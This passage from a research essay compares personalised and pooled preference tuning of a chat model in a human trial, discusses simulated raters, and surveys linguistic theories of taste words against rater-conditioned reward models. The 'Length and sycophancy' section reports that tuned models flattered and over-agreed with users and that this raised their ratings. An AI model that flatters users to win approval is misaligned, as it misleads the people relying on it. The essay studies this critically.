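- The *generic model* was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training.
- *Pooled tuning* trained that model by DPO on all PRISM participants' comparisons together.
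- *Personalised tuning* used the same comparisons but gave the model a vector for each rater.
- *Personalised prompting* left the model's weights alone and put information about the person in its instructions. Depending on the participant, this was demographic details alone or with a GPT-4o summary of their earlier answers and ratings, and the model had eight or 70 billion weights.

In personalised tuning, each rater's vector is a weighted mixture of components that all raters share, much like the shared features in some rater-conditioned reward models. The program places the vector before the prompt in the form of ten artificial tokens. Training minimises

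α · (DPO loss with the rater's own vector) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with a generic vector)

where α is between 0 and 1. The second term prepares the model for people it has no data about.

The trial tested language models tuned by DPO, and participants judged the models' answers rather than their implicit rewards, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Even if a reward model represented someone's taste accurately, the language model could still fail to write an answer that person liked.

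Each participant held four sets of conversations. One was open to any topic, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The original PRISM study did not include emotional wellbeing. Participants first wrote one prompt, saw all four models' answers side by side and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

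| Language model | Favourite first answer | Average rating, compared with generic model | Weekly payment, compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 points | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning produced about three quarters of the rating gain that personalised tuning achieved over the generic model, and the remaining gap of 1.46 points was statistically significant. The difference between the two tuned models in first choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in how often participants ranked each one first after the conversations could easily have arisen by chance. The tuned models' advantage over the generic model did not clearly depend on the subject and held for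 emotional wellbeing.

### Length and sycophancy

The tuned models also wrote longer first answers, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds against the generic model by about 1.25. The observed figures were 1.46 for personalised tuning and 1.31 for pooled tuning, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage in first choices.

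When the researchers controlled for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings. The pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, which suggests that participants disliked its short answers more than the personal information. But controlling for length can remove a real benefit, since a longer answer may contain something useful.

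Tuning made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily and flattered the user. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. Tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. If these relationships are causal, sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the tuned models' ratings and specificity about 2.2.

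These trait figures combine both tuned models, so they do not show whether adding a rater vector made flattery worse. They still illustrate why a widely shared preference is not always a good target for training. A reward model that correctly learns that most people like being agreed with will reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. The participants judged short conversations, but any harm from this might take weeks or months to appear.

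### Simulated participants

The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written preferences. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. The benchmark for both was participants' self-consistency, measured by how closely the ranking derived from each person's ratings matched the ranking they gave directly.

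| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's ratings in the same trial | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Simulated user reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

The figure of 0.57 comes from two judgements of the same conversations in one sitting, so it measures how precisely people report their preferences but not whether they would make the same choice weeks later.

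On average, simulated users matched the human results much better. The four models' overall popularity among simulated users correlated with their popularity among humans at 0.98 or higher in both versions. But with only four models, the correlation can be high even when two of them are in the wrong order. The simulated users who read the human conversations ranked pooled tuning above personalised tuning, reversing the human result that mattered most to the study. Methods that outperform a pooled model in tests with simulated raters may therefore not be better for real people.

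The order of the models also strongly affected the simulated users' rankings. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last one 7.2 per cent, compared with 24.1 and 28.6 per cent for people. The simulated users' conversations were more alike and leaned towards general policy debates, while people raised subjects such as abortion and immigration. These results apply to GPT-4o with a simple profile, and a simulator trained on people's behaviour might do better.

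### Stated preferences after two years

In 2023, PRISM participants described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Of those shown their description again, 92 per cent agreed that it still represented their preferences. About 47 per cent edited it, mostly making small changes. Their stated preferences stayed fairly stable even though the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. Of the themes the researchers identified in the descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent.

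This is limited evidence of stable taste, because participants saw their old description before they said whether they agreed with it. People tend to accept a view they believe is their own, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. Someone who still wants an AI system to be "honest" after two years may also have changed their mind about which of two honest answers is better.

### Reasons for the small personal gain

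Random rating errors probably do not explain the small gap between personalised and pooled tuning. They make the gap harder to measure precisely, but they should not make it smaller on average across many participants.

The personal data may have been too weak. PRISM has an average of about 46 ratings per participant, from roughly five conversations. The ratings were two years old and covered 2023 models' answers to prompts each person had chosen. Bose and colleagues' results on PRISM suggest that even a few judgements per person can be informative, although their pooled model was easy to beat.

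A larger language model or a different method might also have made better use of the same ratings. The trial tested only one way of learning rater vectors, on a fairly small model, and part of the training loss used a generic vector that ignored individual differences. Personal information may still be useful despite the poor result for personalised prompting, because the prompted models wrote shorter answers and the researchers had not optimised their instructions.

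Finally, people's tastes may be largely shared, at least in short conversations. Pooled tuning supports this, since it improved ratings among people from 52 countries even though its training data mixed all their preferences. However, the pooled model could adapt to differences between people that showed in their prompts. If people who ask about religion tend to want one kind of answer and people who ask about politics another, the model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking. The researchers suggest this may have happened, particularly if participants returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier.

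Shared tastes, including tastes linked to a subject, are the best-supported explanation for the 4.33 points that pooled tuning gained. They are a weaker explanation for why the rater vectors added only 1.46 more, because better data or a better method might have revealed larger personal differences. Some of the 1.46 points may not reflect personal differences at all, since the trial had no control in which participants received another person's vector.

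## Linguistic theories of taste words and tests on speakers

John likes a soup and says it is tasty. Mary dislikes it and says, "No, it isn't." Philosophers call a dispute like this, in which neither side seems to be mistaken, a *faultless disagreement*. They call words such as "tasty" and "fun" *predicates of personal taste*.

The dispute is puzzling because at least one of two contradictory statements should be false. *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn, 2005) distinguishes taste from ordinary opinion. Someone who tastes a chilli and concludes that it contains pork also has an opinion, but the cook could prove it wrong.

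Lasersohn objects to treating tastiness as simply a fact about the soup, which would make either John or Mary wrong. He argues that people have an authority over their own enjoyment that they lack over most facts. Someone with an unusual tongue who tries the chilli and likes it is entitled to call it tasty, whereas a colour-blind person may be wrong that a car is red. Lasersohn suggests that when people sometimes defer to wine experts, they defer about a wine's quality, since few people who disliked a wine would call it tasty because an expert did.

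### The taster as part of what is said

*Contextualists* hold that a taste sentence leaves out a taster, whom the context supplies. Glanzberg (2022), in *Judges, Experiencers, and Taste*, defends a version in which "tasty" has a place for an *experiencer*, which speakers often leave silent. In simplified form, his rule is:

"The soup is tasty", said in context c, is true if and only if g(soup, E) > d

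Here g(soup, E) is how good the soup tastes to the experiencer E, and d is how good something has to taste to count as tasty. The context c supplies both E and d.

If each speaker is the experiencer, John has said that the soup tastes good to John, and Mary has said that it doesn't taste good to Mary. Both statements are true, so nobody is mistaken, but they no longer contradict each other. Lasersohn compares this with John saying "I'm a doctor" and Mary answering "No, I'm not a doctor". Her "No" sounds strange because she hasn't denied anything John said, whereas "No" sounds natural in the soup dialogue.

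A contextualist could instead let E be a group that includes both speakers, but then one of them is mistaken when they disagree. If something is tasty for a group only when every member likes it, Mary can refute John by reporting her own dislike. But if Mary speaks first and says that the soup isn't tasty, John can't sensibly reply "Oh yes, it is", although people say such things all the time. If it is enough that most members like it, John's reply makes sense, but the dispute is then about majority opinion. Lasersohn points out that John could hardly change Mary's mind by showing her a survey.

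Glanzberg and another contextualist, Isidora Stojanovic, reply that faultless disagreement is not a distinct phenomenon. They argue that nothing remains to explain once we recognise how flexibly context supplies the experiencer. This avoids the puzzle but rejects an impression that many people have about the dialogue.

Glanzberg also offers grammatical evidence for the silent experiencer. English speakers can name the experiencer by saying "tasty to Mary" or "fun for Mary", but they can't say "tall to Mary". The adjective also determines the preposition, since "fun to me" sounds wrong. Both patterns are usually found when a word has a grammatical slot for the person or thing being named.

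A second piece of evidence comes from sentences such as "It is fun to play basketball", where the people having fun are the people playing. When the sentence names the experiencer, that person must also do the activity. "Max said that it was fun for Mary to disguise himself as a doctor" is ungrammatical because the person in disguise has to be Mary.

Linguists still dispute this evidence, and it would not establish contextualism even if they all accepted it, because relativism is also compatible with a silent place. In Tamina Stephenson's theory, for example, the silent place can hold the relativist's judge.

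### Truth relative to a judge

Lasersohn's own solution leaves the taster out of what John says and makes the truth of his statement depend on a *judge*:

"The soup is tasty" is true at (w, t, j) if and only if the soup tastes good to j at time t in world w

Semanticists already evaluate sentences relative to a world, which is a complete way things could be, and often a time. Lasersohn adds a judge, the individual j. The content of a sentence is the set of all combinations of world, time and judge that make it true, and this set is the same whether John or Mary speaks. Two contents contradict each other if no combination makes both true.

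In the soup dialogue, John's claim that the soup is tasty is true with John as judge, and Mary's claim that it is not tasty is true with Mary as judge. They still contradict each other, because no judge makes both claims true at the same time in the same world.

Lasersohn treats "for Mary" as changing the judge to Mary. "The soup is tasty for Mary" is true relative to any judge exactly when "The soup is tasty" is true relative to Mary. If John is the judge of his own remark, "It's tasty" and "It's tasty for me" are true in the same circumstances, but they have different contents. Mary disputes the soup's tastiness if she answers "No" to the first, whereas answering "No" to the second tells John that he doesn't like it.

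However, speakers can express contradictory contents without disagreeing. Suppose one person says "It's raining" on Monday and another says "It isn't raining" on Tuesday. If the content leaves the time open, their contents contradict each other, but the speakers don't disagree. Lasersohn's system avoids this by adding an operator that ties an ordinary statement to the time when someone makes it. He doesn't tie statements to a particular judge, so a critic could ask why two people with different judges still disagree when two people talking about different days do not.

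Lasersohn's account suggests an answer. He holds that people normally use themselves as the judge, both when they make a statement and when they consider someone else's. Mary therefore judges John's remark by her own taste and finds it false, whereas on Tuesday people still judge Monday's weather report by Monday's weather.

### Changing one's mind about fish sticks

John MacFarlane's version of relativism gives the person who evaluates a remark a larger role. In the preface to his 2014 book *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane explains that making truth depend on a judge or a standard of taste does not by itself produce the most interesting kind of relativism. The important question for him is whether truth can vary with the *context of assessment*, the situation of a person who is evaluating the remark. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, gives a rule in this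 style, which for the soup comes to:

"The soup is tasty", used in context c₁ and assessed from context c₂, is true if and only if the soup is tasty by the standard of the assessor in c₂

John's remark is true and Mary's is false as assessed by John, and the reverse holds as assessed by Mary. Every assessor with a view finds exactly one of the two speakers right, which explains the contradiction, but assessors differ on which one.

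MacFarlane adds two rules about assertion, which Kneer quotes in *Predicates of Personal Taste*. The first is that a speaker may assert something only if it is true as assessed from the speaker's context at that moment. John and Mary both follow this rule, and in this sense neither is at fault. The second is that a speaker must retract an earlier assertion that is not true as assessed from the speaker's present context.

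The second rule matters because the first involves only one context, in which the speaker is also the assessor. MacFarlane gives the example of telling his mother as a child that fish sticks were tasty. He now dislikes them, so he thinks he was wrong and would take the remark back if reminded of it.

The theories therefore differ over old remarks as well as other people's remarks. The table covers the case where John liked the soup when he spoke.

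| Theory | Mary, who dislikes the soup, assesses John's remark | John, who now dislikes the soup, assesses his old remark |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with the speaker as experiencer | True | True |
| Lasersohn, with the assessor as judge | False | True |
| MacFarlane | False | False |

Lasersohn's system gives "true" in the last column because it keeps the time of the remark fixed, and John liked the soup then. Only MacFarlane's theory requires John to take the remark back. Many people would instead say "I used to like it", so the retraction rule is the part of the theory that is easiest to challenge. The evidence for and against the rule comes mainly from experiments on speakers.

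### Generalising about tasters

A *generic* account treats John's remark as a generalisation about people:

"The soup is tasty" is true if and only if, in general, the soup tastes good to people

John and Mary then contradict each other because they make opposite claims about people in general. But at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement isn't faultless.

Lasersohn objects to the theory that "fun" means fun for people in general, because people call things fun even when they know that hardly anyone would agree. He imagines John happily cataloguing his paper clip collection, and John can say "This is fun!" even if he is sure that everyone else would be bored. Likewise, "This is fun, but most people would hate it" makes sense, although it should be a contradiction under that theory.

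Defenders can restrict the generalisation to people who resemble the speaker in relevant ways. John would then be talking about people with his enthusiasm for paper clips. His claim could be true even if he were the only one, because a generalisation can be true without examples. Lasersohn himself mentions the sentence "John handles the mail arriving from Antarctica", which can describe John's job even if no such mail ever arrives.

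But the restriction brings back the original problem. If John generalises about people like John and Mary about people like Mary, they are again talking about different groups and don't contradict each other. Glanzberg mentions that Hazel Pearson and Friederike Moltmann emphasise the generic character of the experiencer more than its dependence on context. To explain the soup dialogue, such an account has to attribute the same generalisation to both speakers and explain why each can rely on their own reaction.

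### Having tasted the thing

If someone says that the crème caramel is delicious, listeners will assume that she has tried it. Ninan calls this an *acquaintance inference*. Listeners wouldn't assume anything so definite about how she knows if she said that it contains cardamom. The inference is hard to cancel, since "The crème caramel is delicious, but I haven't tried it" sounds odd. Whether listeners draw it depends on how the speaker uses "delicious".

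| What the speaker says | What the listener infers |
|---|---|
| The crème caramel is delicious. | She has tasted it. |
| The crème caramel is not delicious. | She has tasted it. |
| The crème caramel might be delicious. | Nothing about tasting |
| Either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious. | She has tasted at least one of them. |
| Either the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't. | Nothing about tasting |
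| Exactly two things on the table are delicious. | She has tasted everything on the table. |

According to one explanation, people should assert only what they know, and they normally can't know whether something is delicious without tasting it. This accounts for the first three rows but makes no prediction about the fourth, because the principle about tasting concerns a single dish. Ninan considers adding that anyone who knows that one of two dishes is delicious must know which one. But a guest who tried one of the two without learning its name could say that one of them is delicious but not know which.

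Another explanation treats tasting as a *presupposition*, something the speaker takes for granted. "Sue stopped smoking" and "Sue didn't stop smoking" both presuppose that Sue used to smoke. The first two rows fit this pattern, but "Sue might have stopped smoking" still presupposes that she smoked, while "might be delicious" doesn't suggest that the speaker has tasted anything.

Pranav Anand and Natasha Korotkova add a mechanism that lets "might" remove the presupposition. Ninan argues that the last two rows remain a problem. If "delicious" has no truth value for an untasted dish, it is hard to see how "Either it is delicious or it isn't" could be true. And "Exactly two students stopped smoking" can be true when the other students never smoked, but a guest can't say that exactly two desserts are delicious if she hasn't tried them all.

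### Expressing a liking

Ninan's explanation is a form of *expressivism*, the view that calling a dish delicious expresses the speaker's liking for it. An older and simpler version treats "This is fun!" as an outburst like "Whee!", which is neither true nor false. On this version, John and Mary would express opposite feelings, and neither could be mistaken.

Lasersohn rejects that version because taste sentences behave like ordinary statements. Mary can answer "This is fun!" with "That's not true!", but the same answer to "Whee!" would be bizarre. Taste sentences also appear in arguments, such as "If the roller coaster has a loop, it is fun; it has a loop; therefore, it is fun." This argument is valid, which is hard to explain if its conclusion cannot be true.

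Ninan avoids these problems by keeping an ordinary theory of sentence meaning and putting the expression of liking into a rule about when people may assert a sentence. His rule starts from a person's record of what they have tasted and whether they liked it. Suppose a guest has tried the crème caramel and liked it, tried the sponge cake and disliked it, and not tried the apple tart. There are two ways to complete her record, one in which she likes the tart and one in which she doesn't. With n untried dishes, there would be 2ⁿ ways.

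She may assert a sentence only if she believes it and it is true on every completion of her record. She may assert neither "The apple tart is delicious" nor "The apple tart is not delicious", because each is false on one of the two completions. She may assert "Either the apple tart is delicious or it isn't", because it is true on both. "Exactly one of the three is delicious" is true only if she dislikes the tart, so she has to taste the tart first. By the same rule, she must have tasted and liked at least one of two desserts to say that one of them is delicious, as the fourth row of the table shows.

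Under this rule, "might" and "believe" concern what the person is *disposed* to like rather than the record. A guest who hears everyone praising the tart can therefore believe that it is delicious. On the contextualist version of Ninan's theory, if she called it delicious and was disposed to like it, she would be saying something true but breaking the rule on assertion.

In the soup dialogue, both speakers follow the rule, because John has tasted and liked the soup and Mary has tasted and disliked it. Ninan shows that the rule is compatible with contextualism, with MacFarlane's relativism and with a "pure" expressivism in which taste sentences have no truth value in a context, so the acquaintance inference can't be used to choose between these theories. He leaves it to each theory to say whether John and Mary contradict each other and how they disagree. Pure expressivists still have to explain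 how two people disagree when neither has said anything true or false.

### Judging from another standpoint

Speakers sometimes use taste words from someone else's standpoint, which Lasersohn calls *exocentric*, rather than from their own, which he calls *autocentric*. For example, if Mary asks how their two-year-old son liked the amusement park, John might answer that the merry-go-round was fun but the water slide was a little too scary. He is reporting the child's reactions, whatever his own were.

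People also take another person's standpoint when they try to persuade someone. If John wants Mary to go bowling and says "Come on! It'll be fun!", he is predicting that Mary, or both of them, will enjoy it. If he says "Bowling is fun" instead, he is most naturally expressing his own taste and offering it as a reason to think that Mary might agree. In fiction, a narrator can write "Roller coasters were fun" while describing a character's thoughts, and readers understand that the character enjoys them.

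Questions usually concern the listener's standpoint, so someone who asks "Is this fun?" usually wants to know whether the listener is having fun. Lasersohn explains this without a special rule for questions. A question invites the listener to make a statement, and people normally make statements from their own standpoint.

The acquaintance inference applies to the person whose standpoint the speaker adopts. In Ninan's example, a speaker reports that Sue is having a good holiday in Sardinia and that the seafood is delicious. Listeners infer that Sue has tried the seafood, but not that the speaker has.

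A person can also take no particular standpoint, which Lasersohn calls an *acentric* stance. Someone who thinks no taste is better than another may decline to say whether roller coasters are really fun. In Lasersohn's theory, "roller coasters are fun" then has no truth value because nobody serves as judge, but it keeps its meaning. This may be why people can find a disagreement faultless when they consider it from outside, although they would take a side if they tried the soup themselves.

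### "Tasty" and "tastier than"

Taste disputes can concern two different things. One is how good the soup tastes, and the other is how good a soup has to taste before it counts as tasty. Silk, in *Evaluational Adjectives*, separates them with *measure functions*, which assign each thing a degree. The measure function for "tall" assigns people their heights. For "tasty", Silk uses a function T that assigns degrees of tastiness according to some body of tastes, which he calls a *perspective*:

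"This cake is tasty" is true if and only if T(this cake) ≥ s(T)

"Alice's cake is tastier than Bert's" is true if and only if T(Alice's cake) > T(Bert's cake)

Here s(T) is the lowest degree that counts as tasty. The context has to supply both T and s for "tasty", but only T for "tastier than".

"Tall" also needs a standard, but its measure function doesn't depend on a perspective. If people agree that Alice is 70 inches tall and Bert is 67, they can still argue about whether Bert counts as tall, but not about whether he is taller than Alice. By contrast, two people who agree about the cakes' sugar content and about each other's reactions can still dispute which cake is tastier, because one of them thinks that Alice's is too sweet.

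The verb "find" shows the same difference. "I find the cake tasty" and "I find Alice's cake tastier than Bert's" are both natural. "I find Bert tall" is acceptable if people are discussing what counts as tall, but "I find Bert taller than Ed" is odd.

Silk uses an example to distinguish "I find it tasty" from "It's tasty to me." Most cats devour a new brand of cat food, but a few fussy Persian and Siamese cats refuse it. One person says the food is tasty to cats. Another, who thinks only refined cats have good taste, says it isn't. They agree about how each cat reacted, and neither of them eats cat food, but only the first person *finds* the food tasty *to cats*. The phrase "to cats" names the experiencers, while "find" introduces the perspective of the person who decides which reactions matter. A theory with a single place for the taster would have trouble representing both roles.

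Silk also uses the two functions to describe what a conversation accomplishes. Suppose, for illustration, that the speakers haven't settled whether a cake's degree of tastiness is 5, 8 or 9, or whether the standard is 7, 8 or 9. That leaves nine combinations. If everyone accepts that the cake is tasty, they rule out the four in which its degree falls below the standard: the three with a degree of 5, and the one with a degree of 8 and a standard of 9. The other five combinations still leave both the degree and the standard unsettled.

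Silk extends the analysis to words such as "beautiful" and "likely", replacing the body of tastes with aesthetic values or probabilities. The analysis helps identify what John and Mary are arguing about. Silk states it in contextualist terms but says that other theorists could adapt it, so it doesn't by itself determine whether John and Mary are both right.

### Disputes about which standard to adopt

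Two people can agree on all the facts about a thing and still argue about what to call it. They may know exactly how much money Rita has but disagree about whether she is rich. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call this kind of dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation*. Each speaker uses the word in a way that promotes a particular standard, and the dispute is about which standard to adopt.

This gives contextualists another reply to the objection about lost disagreement. John's and Mary's statements may be compatible, because each is true by the speaker's own standard. But the two are still in conflict if John wants Mary to accept his standard and Mary wants John to accept hers.

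The explanation works well when people have to make a joint decision. In one of Silk's examples, two people taste ice cream cakes for a friend's birthday. They agree about how good a cake tastes, but one calls it tasty and the other says it isn't and they should keep looking. They are deciding how good a birthday cake has to be. It is less clear why John and Mary would negotiate if they have finished their soup and have nothing to decide.

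Lasersohn argues that conflicts over standards can't explain the contradiction, because we can report it as two incompatible beliefs: "John thinks the soup is tasty, but Mary thinks it isn't". He adopts the usual theory, from David Kaplan, that verbs such as "think" relate a person to the content of a sentence. On that theory, the conflict must lie in the content.

The argument may also apply to words like "tall". Suppose John and Mary both know that Richard Feynman was 5 feet 9 inches tall, but only John would call that tall. We can report that John believes Feynman was tall and Mary believes he wasn't, although they disagree only about the standard. A referee raised this case with Lasersohn, who acknowledges that it may be as problematic for Kaplan's theory as the sentences about taste. He also accepts that rejecting the theory could make some of the explanations he dismissed available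 again.

Silk avoids the word "metalinguistic" because people who argue about what counts as tasty or rich are usually not concerned with words. *The tasty, the bold, and the beautiful* questions the assumption, shared by nearly all these theories, that calling a dish tasty means evaluating it as good or pleasing by the standard of some person or group.

### Kneer's experiments

For years, philosophers defended these theories mainly with example dialogues and their own sense of what sounds right. Kneer tested MacFarlane's retraction rule on ordinary speakers in three online experiments. He recruited 747 people and kept 548 after excluding those who weren't native English speakers, failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds.

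The first experiment was based on MacFarlane's example. John, aged five, loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later, he no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally told him his earlier claim was false. Others read that she told him he was required to take it back. Participants rated their agreement with Sally from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). A second story replaced the fish sticks with building sandcastles, which John had called great fun.

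People might excuse a child, or feel that nobody needs to retract a remark after 20 years. The second experiment was therefore about a man called Ben, who praised salmon on his birthday and stopped liking it within a few weeks.

The third experiment added two comparison cases to all three stories. In one, the speaker liked the thing both times, so the old remark is true on every theory. In the other, he disliked it both times but had praised it anyway, so contextualists and MacFarlane agree that the remark was false. The table gives the average ratings.

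| Case | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Fish sticks: liked then, disliked now | 2.24 | 2.77 |
| Sandcastles: liked then, disliked now | 2.21 | 2.34 |
| Salmon: liked then, disliked now | 2.41 | 2.51 |
| Third experiment: liked then, disliked now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Third experiment: liked both times | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Third experiment: disliked both times | 5.96 | 4.25 |

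MacFarlane's theory predicts that people will treat a speaker who has changed his taste like one who disliked the food all along. Instead, participants treated him much more like a speaker whose taste had stayed the same. The average ratings for a changed taste were all significantly below the midpoint of 4. Participants were slightly more willing to demand a retraction after a change of taste than when the speaker still liked the food (2.05 against 1.30). This difference just reached statistical significance and was the only sign of a retraction effect.

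Kneer concludes that the results confirm contextualism and refute MacFarlane's predictions. He also doubts that any retraction rule governs assertion, because participants were undecided about retraction (4.25) even when the speaker had never liked the thing he praised.

### Replies and further tests

The rating of 4.25 also shows that the question about retraction is an imprecise measure. People may think it excessive to *require* anyone to take back a remark about fish sticks, however false it was. Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin obtained results that may support the opposite conclusion for sentences such as "The keys might be in the desk", and Kneer attributes this to how they phrased the retraction question, which differed from MacFarlane's rule. Asking whether Ben still stands by what he said might therefore produce more agreement than asking whether he is required to take it back.

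The comparison case is also imperfect because a boy who hates fish sticks but calls them delicious is lying, joking or being polite. Participants may have called his remark false, or wanted him to take it back, because it was insincere. If so, the large difference between 1.72 and 5.96 could partly reflect their judgments of his honesty.

On MacFarlane's theory, the truth of a remark depends on the assessor's taste, so participants who enjoy fish sticks should call John's old remark true, whatever John thinks of them now. Kneer did not take participants' own tastes into account, so people who like fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon could have produced the low ratings for "false". But the theory predicts that those people would also call the remark true when the speaker had disliked the thing all along, and participants overwhelmingly called it false. Unless they did so because they thought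 the speaker was insincere, they apparently judged each remark by the speaker's taste when he made it.

That pattern fits contextualism, but Lasersohn's relativist system gives the same results if participants took the speaker's standpoint, because that system keeps the time of the remark fixed. The experiments therefore count more against MacFarlane's version of relativism than against relativism in general.

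Glanzberg reports that Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou found evidence in 2020 that seems to support specific forms of relativism, and that Kneer criticised their design in 2022 and presented further evidence for contextualism. In *Taste predicates and retraction data*, Wyatt and Ulatowski propose a better framework for studying retraction. Glanzberg prefers contextualism but thinks there are too few studies to settle the debate.

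Kneer's experiments also don't test faultless disagreement, since they concern one person whose taste changes. In the soup dialogue, two people have different tastes at the same time, which is the hardest case for contextualists to explain. Researchers could test this case directly by describing John and Mary's exchange and asking participants separately whether the two disagree, whether John is mistaken and whether Mary is mistaken. They could use disputes about who is taller or what a dish contains as comparisons. If most participants said that John and Mary disagree and that neither is mistaken, contextualists would find it harder to deny that faultless disagreement exists. If most accepted only one of these claims, relativists would have less to explain.

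## Reward models compared with theories of taste words

A rater-conditioned reward model and a theory of "tasty" both take a thing and a person and return a value, but research on the two seems to have developed largely apart. In *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026) brought the linguistics of taste words into machine learning, but they used it to detect AI-written peer reviews. Their program estimates how subjective each sentence is and does not represent whose taste it expresses. The parallels between reward models and theories of taste are therefore an interpretation, not an established result in either field.

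### Where the two formalisms match

Silk's measure function for "tasty" assigns each thing a degree of tastiness. Here, T_j is the measure function that reflects judge j's tastes. A rater-conditioned reward model has a similar function, r(x, y, z), which scores answer y to prompt x for the rater with vector z.

| Theory of taste words | Rater-conditioned reward model |
|---|---|
| A dish | An answer y to a prompt x |
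| The judge j | The rater vector z |
| Degree of tastiness, T_j(dish) | Score, r(x, y, z) |
| "A is tastier than B": T_j(A) > T_j(B) | A scores higher than B: r(x, A, z) > r(x, B, z) |
| Dimensions such as sweetness and texture, with priorities | Features φ(x, y), with personal weights w_h |
| The threshold for counting as tasty | No counterpart if the model learns only from comparisons |

The row on dimensions comes from a dialogue in which one speaker prefers Alice's cake for its sweetness and the other replies that texture matters more. Silk suggests that the context supplies a set of dimensions, their priorities and a rule for combining them. Reward models with shared features have all three, but they use the same rule, a weighted sum, for everyone. People can disagree about the rule. In another of Silk's examples, two people agree about what matters when a lifeguard must choose which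 group of children to save first, but one judges each plan by its best possible outcome and the other by its expected outcome. Similarly, a rater might judge an answer by its worst flaw instead of adding up its merits. Personal weights could represent this only if the network had learned "worst flaw" as a feature.

The two formalisms also use numbers differently. Silk's degrees only need to rank things, whereas the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores determines how often a rater will choose each answer. This helps with a puzzle that Silk raises about coffee. Someone who likes sweet coffee doesn't care about one more microgram of sugar, so in a long series of cups, each with a microgram more than the last, every cup seems as good as the next. This seems to imply that the first cup is as good as the final one, although the final one is much sweeter and clearly better. In a Bradley-Terry model,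 each step could raise the score by 0.01. People would choose the sweeter of two neighbouring cups 50.25 per cent of the time, which looks like indifference, but if the cups were 300 steps apart, they would choose the sweeter one 95 per cent of the time.

### Why the match does not favour relativism

The fact that r(x, y, z) varies with the rater is consistent with both relativism and contextualism, since both make the truth of "The soup is tasty" depend on a taster. Contextualists include the taster in what the speaker says. Stojanovic argues in *Talking about Taste* that, as far as semantics goes, the two accounts are little more than notational variants, because they give a sentence the same truth value once the relevant parameters are set. Similarly, the network returns the same number whether a programmer thinks of z as part of the question or as the setting for answering it.

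*No matter who* (Pérez-Navarro, 2021) describes Lasersohn's reply that the theories still assign different contents to the same sentence. A reward model has inputs and an output but nothing that corresponds to content, so it cannot show which theory is right about content.

According to Pérez-Navarro, Stojanovic later traced the remaining difference to a rule about where the judge comes from. In simplified form:

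Contextualism: a sentence used in context c is true if it is true at (w_c, t_c, j_c)

Relativism: a sentence used in context u and assessed from context a is true if it is true at (w_u, t_u, j_a)

Here w, t and j are the world, time and judge that each context supplies. For a reward model, software outside the network performs the corresponding step by selecting a rater vector. It can select the vector of the person who made the comparison, the vector of the person now using the chatbot, or one that represents no particular person.

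Evidence about disagreement, retraction, and reports of what people think might separate the theories. For example, *Relative truth, speaker commitment, and control of implicit arguments* (2009) argues that relativism naturally explains how people understand taste words in some of these reports, while theories with a hidden taster need a special rule. A reward model doesn't represent disagreement, retraction, or such reports. If answer A scores higher than B with John's vector and lower with Mary's, the network has produced different outputs for different inputs, and nothing in it makes those outputs contradictory.

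A reward model also doesn't represent retraction. Suppose John used to choose long answers and now chooses short ones. A developer who wants to predict his next choice should give less weight to his old comparisons. Contextualists and MacFarlane would disagree about whether those comparisons are now wrong, but the developer would give them less weight either way.

### Whether a pooled score means "people generally prefer this"

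A pooled reward model has no input for the judge, so it most resembles the generic account, on which "tasty" means that something tastes good to people in general. On that account, a higher score for B than for A would mean that people generally prefer B. But in the earlier example with five raters, the model ranks B first even though three of the five prefer A, so a higher score can mean something else.

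Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, B's higher score means that B wins more often than A when a randomly chosen rater compares each with a randomly chosen rival. The score generalises over rivals as well as people, so adding or removing a third answer can reverse the order of A and B, although that change should not affect whether people generally prefer A to B.

A generalisation about taste does not have to count everyone's judgement. Someone who says that a soup tastes good to people can ignore a guest with a heavy cold. A pooled model, however, is trained on all the comparisons, including careless clicks, and a rater who supplies 500 comparisons has as much weight as 50 raters who supply ten each. The generic reading is still a reasonable approximation if the raters represent the relevant population, contribute equally and have majority preferences that match the Borda order.

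### Distributional scores and claims about many judges

A distributional reward model is closer to a theory that makes claims about some, most or all judges. The range it gives an answer runs from the ratings of the people who like the answer least to the ratings of those who like it most.

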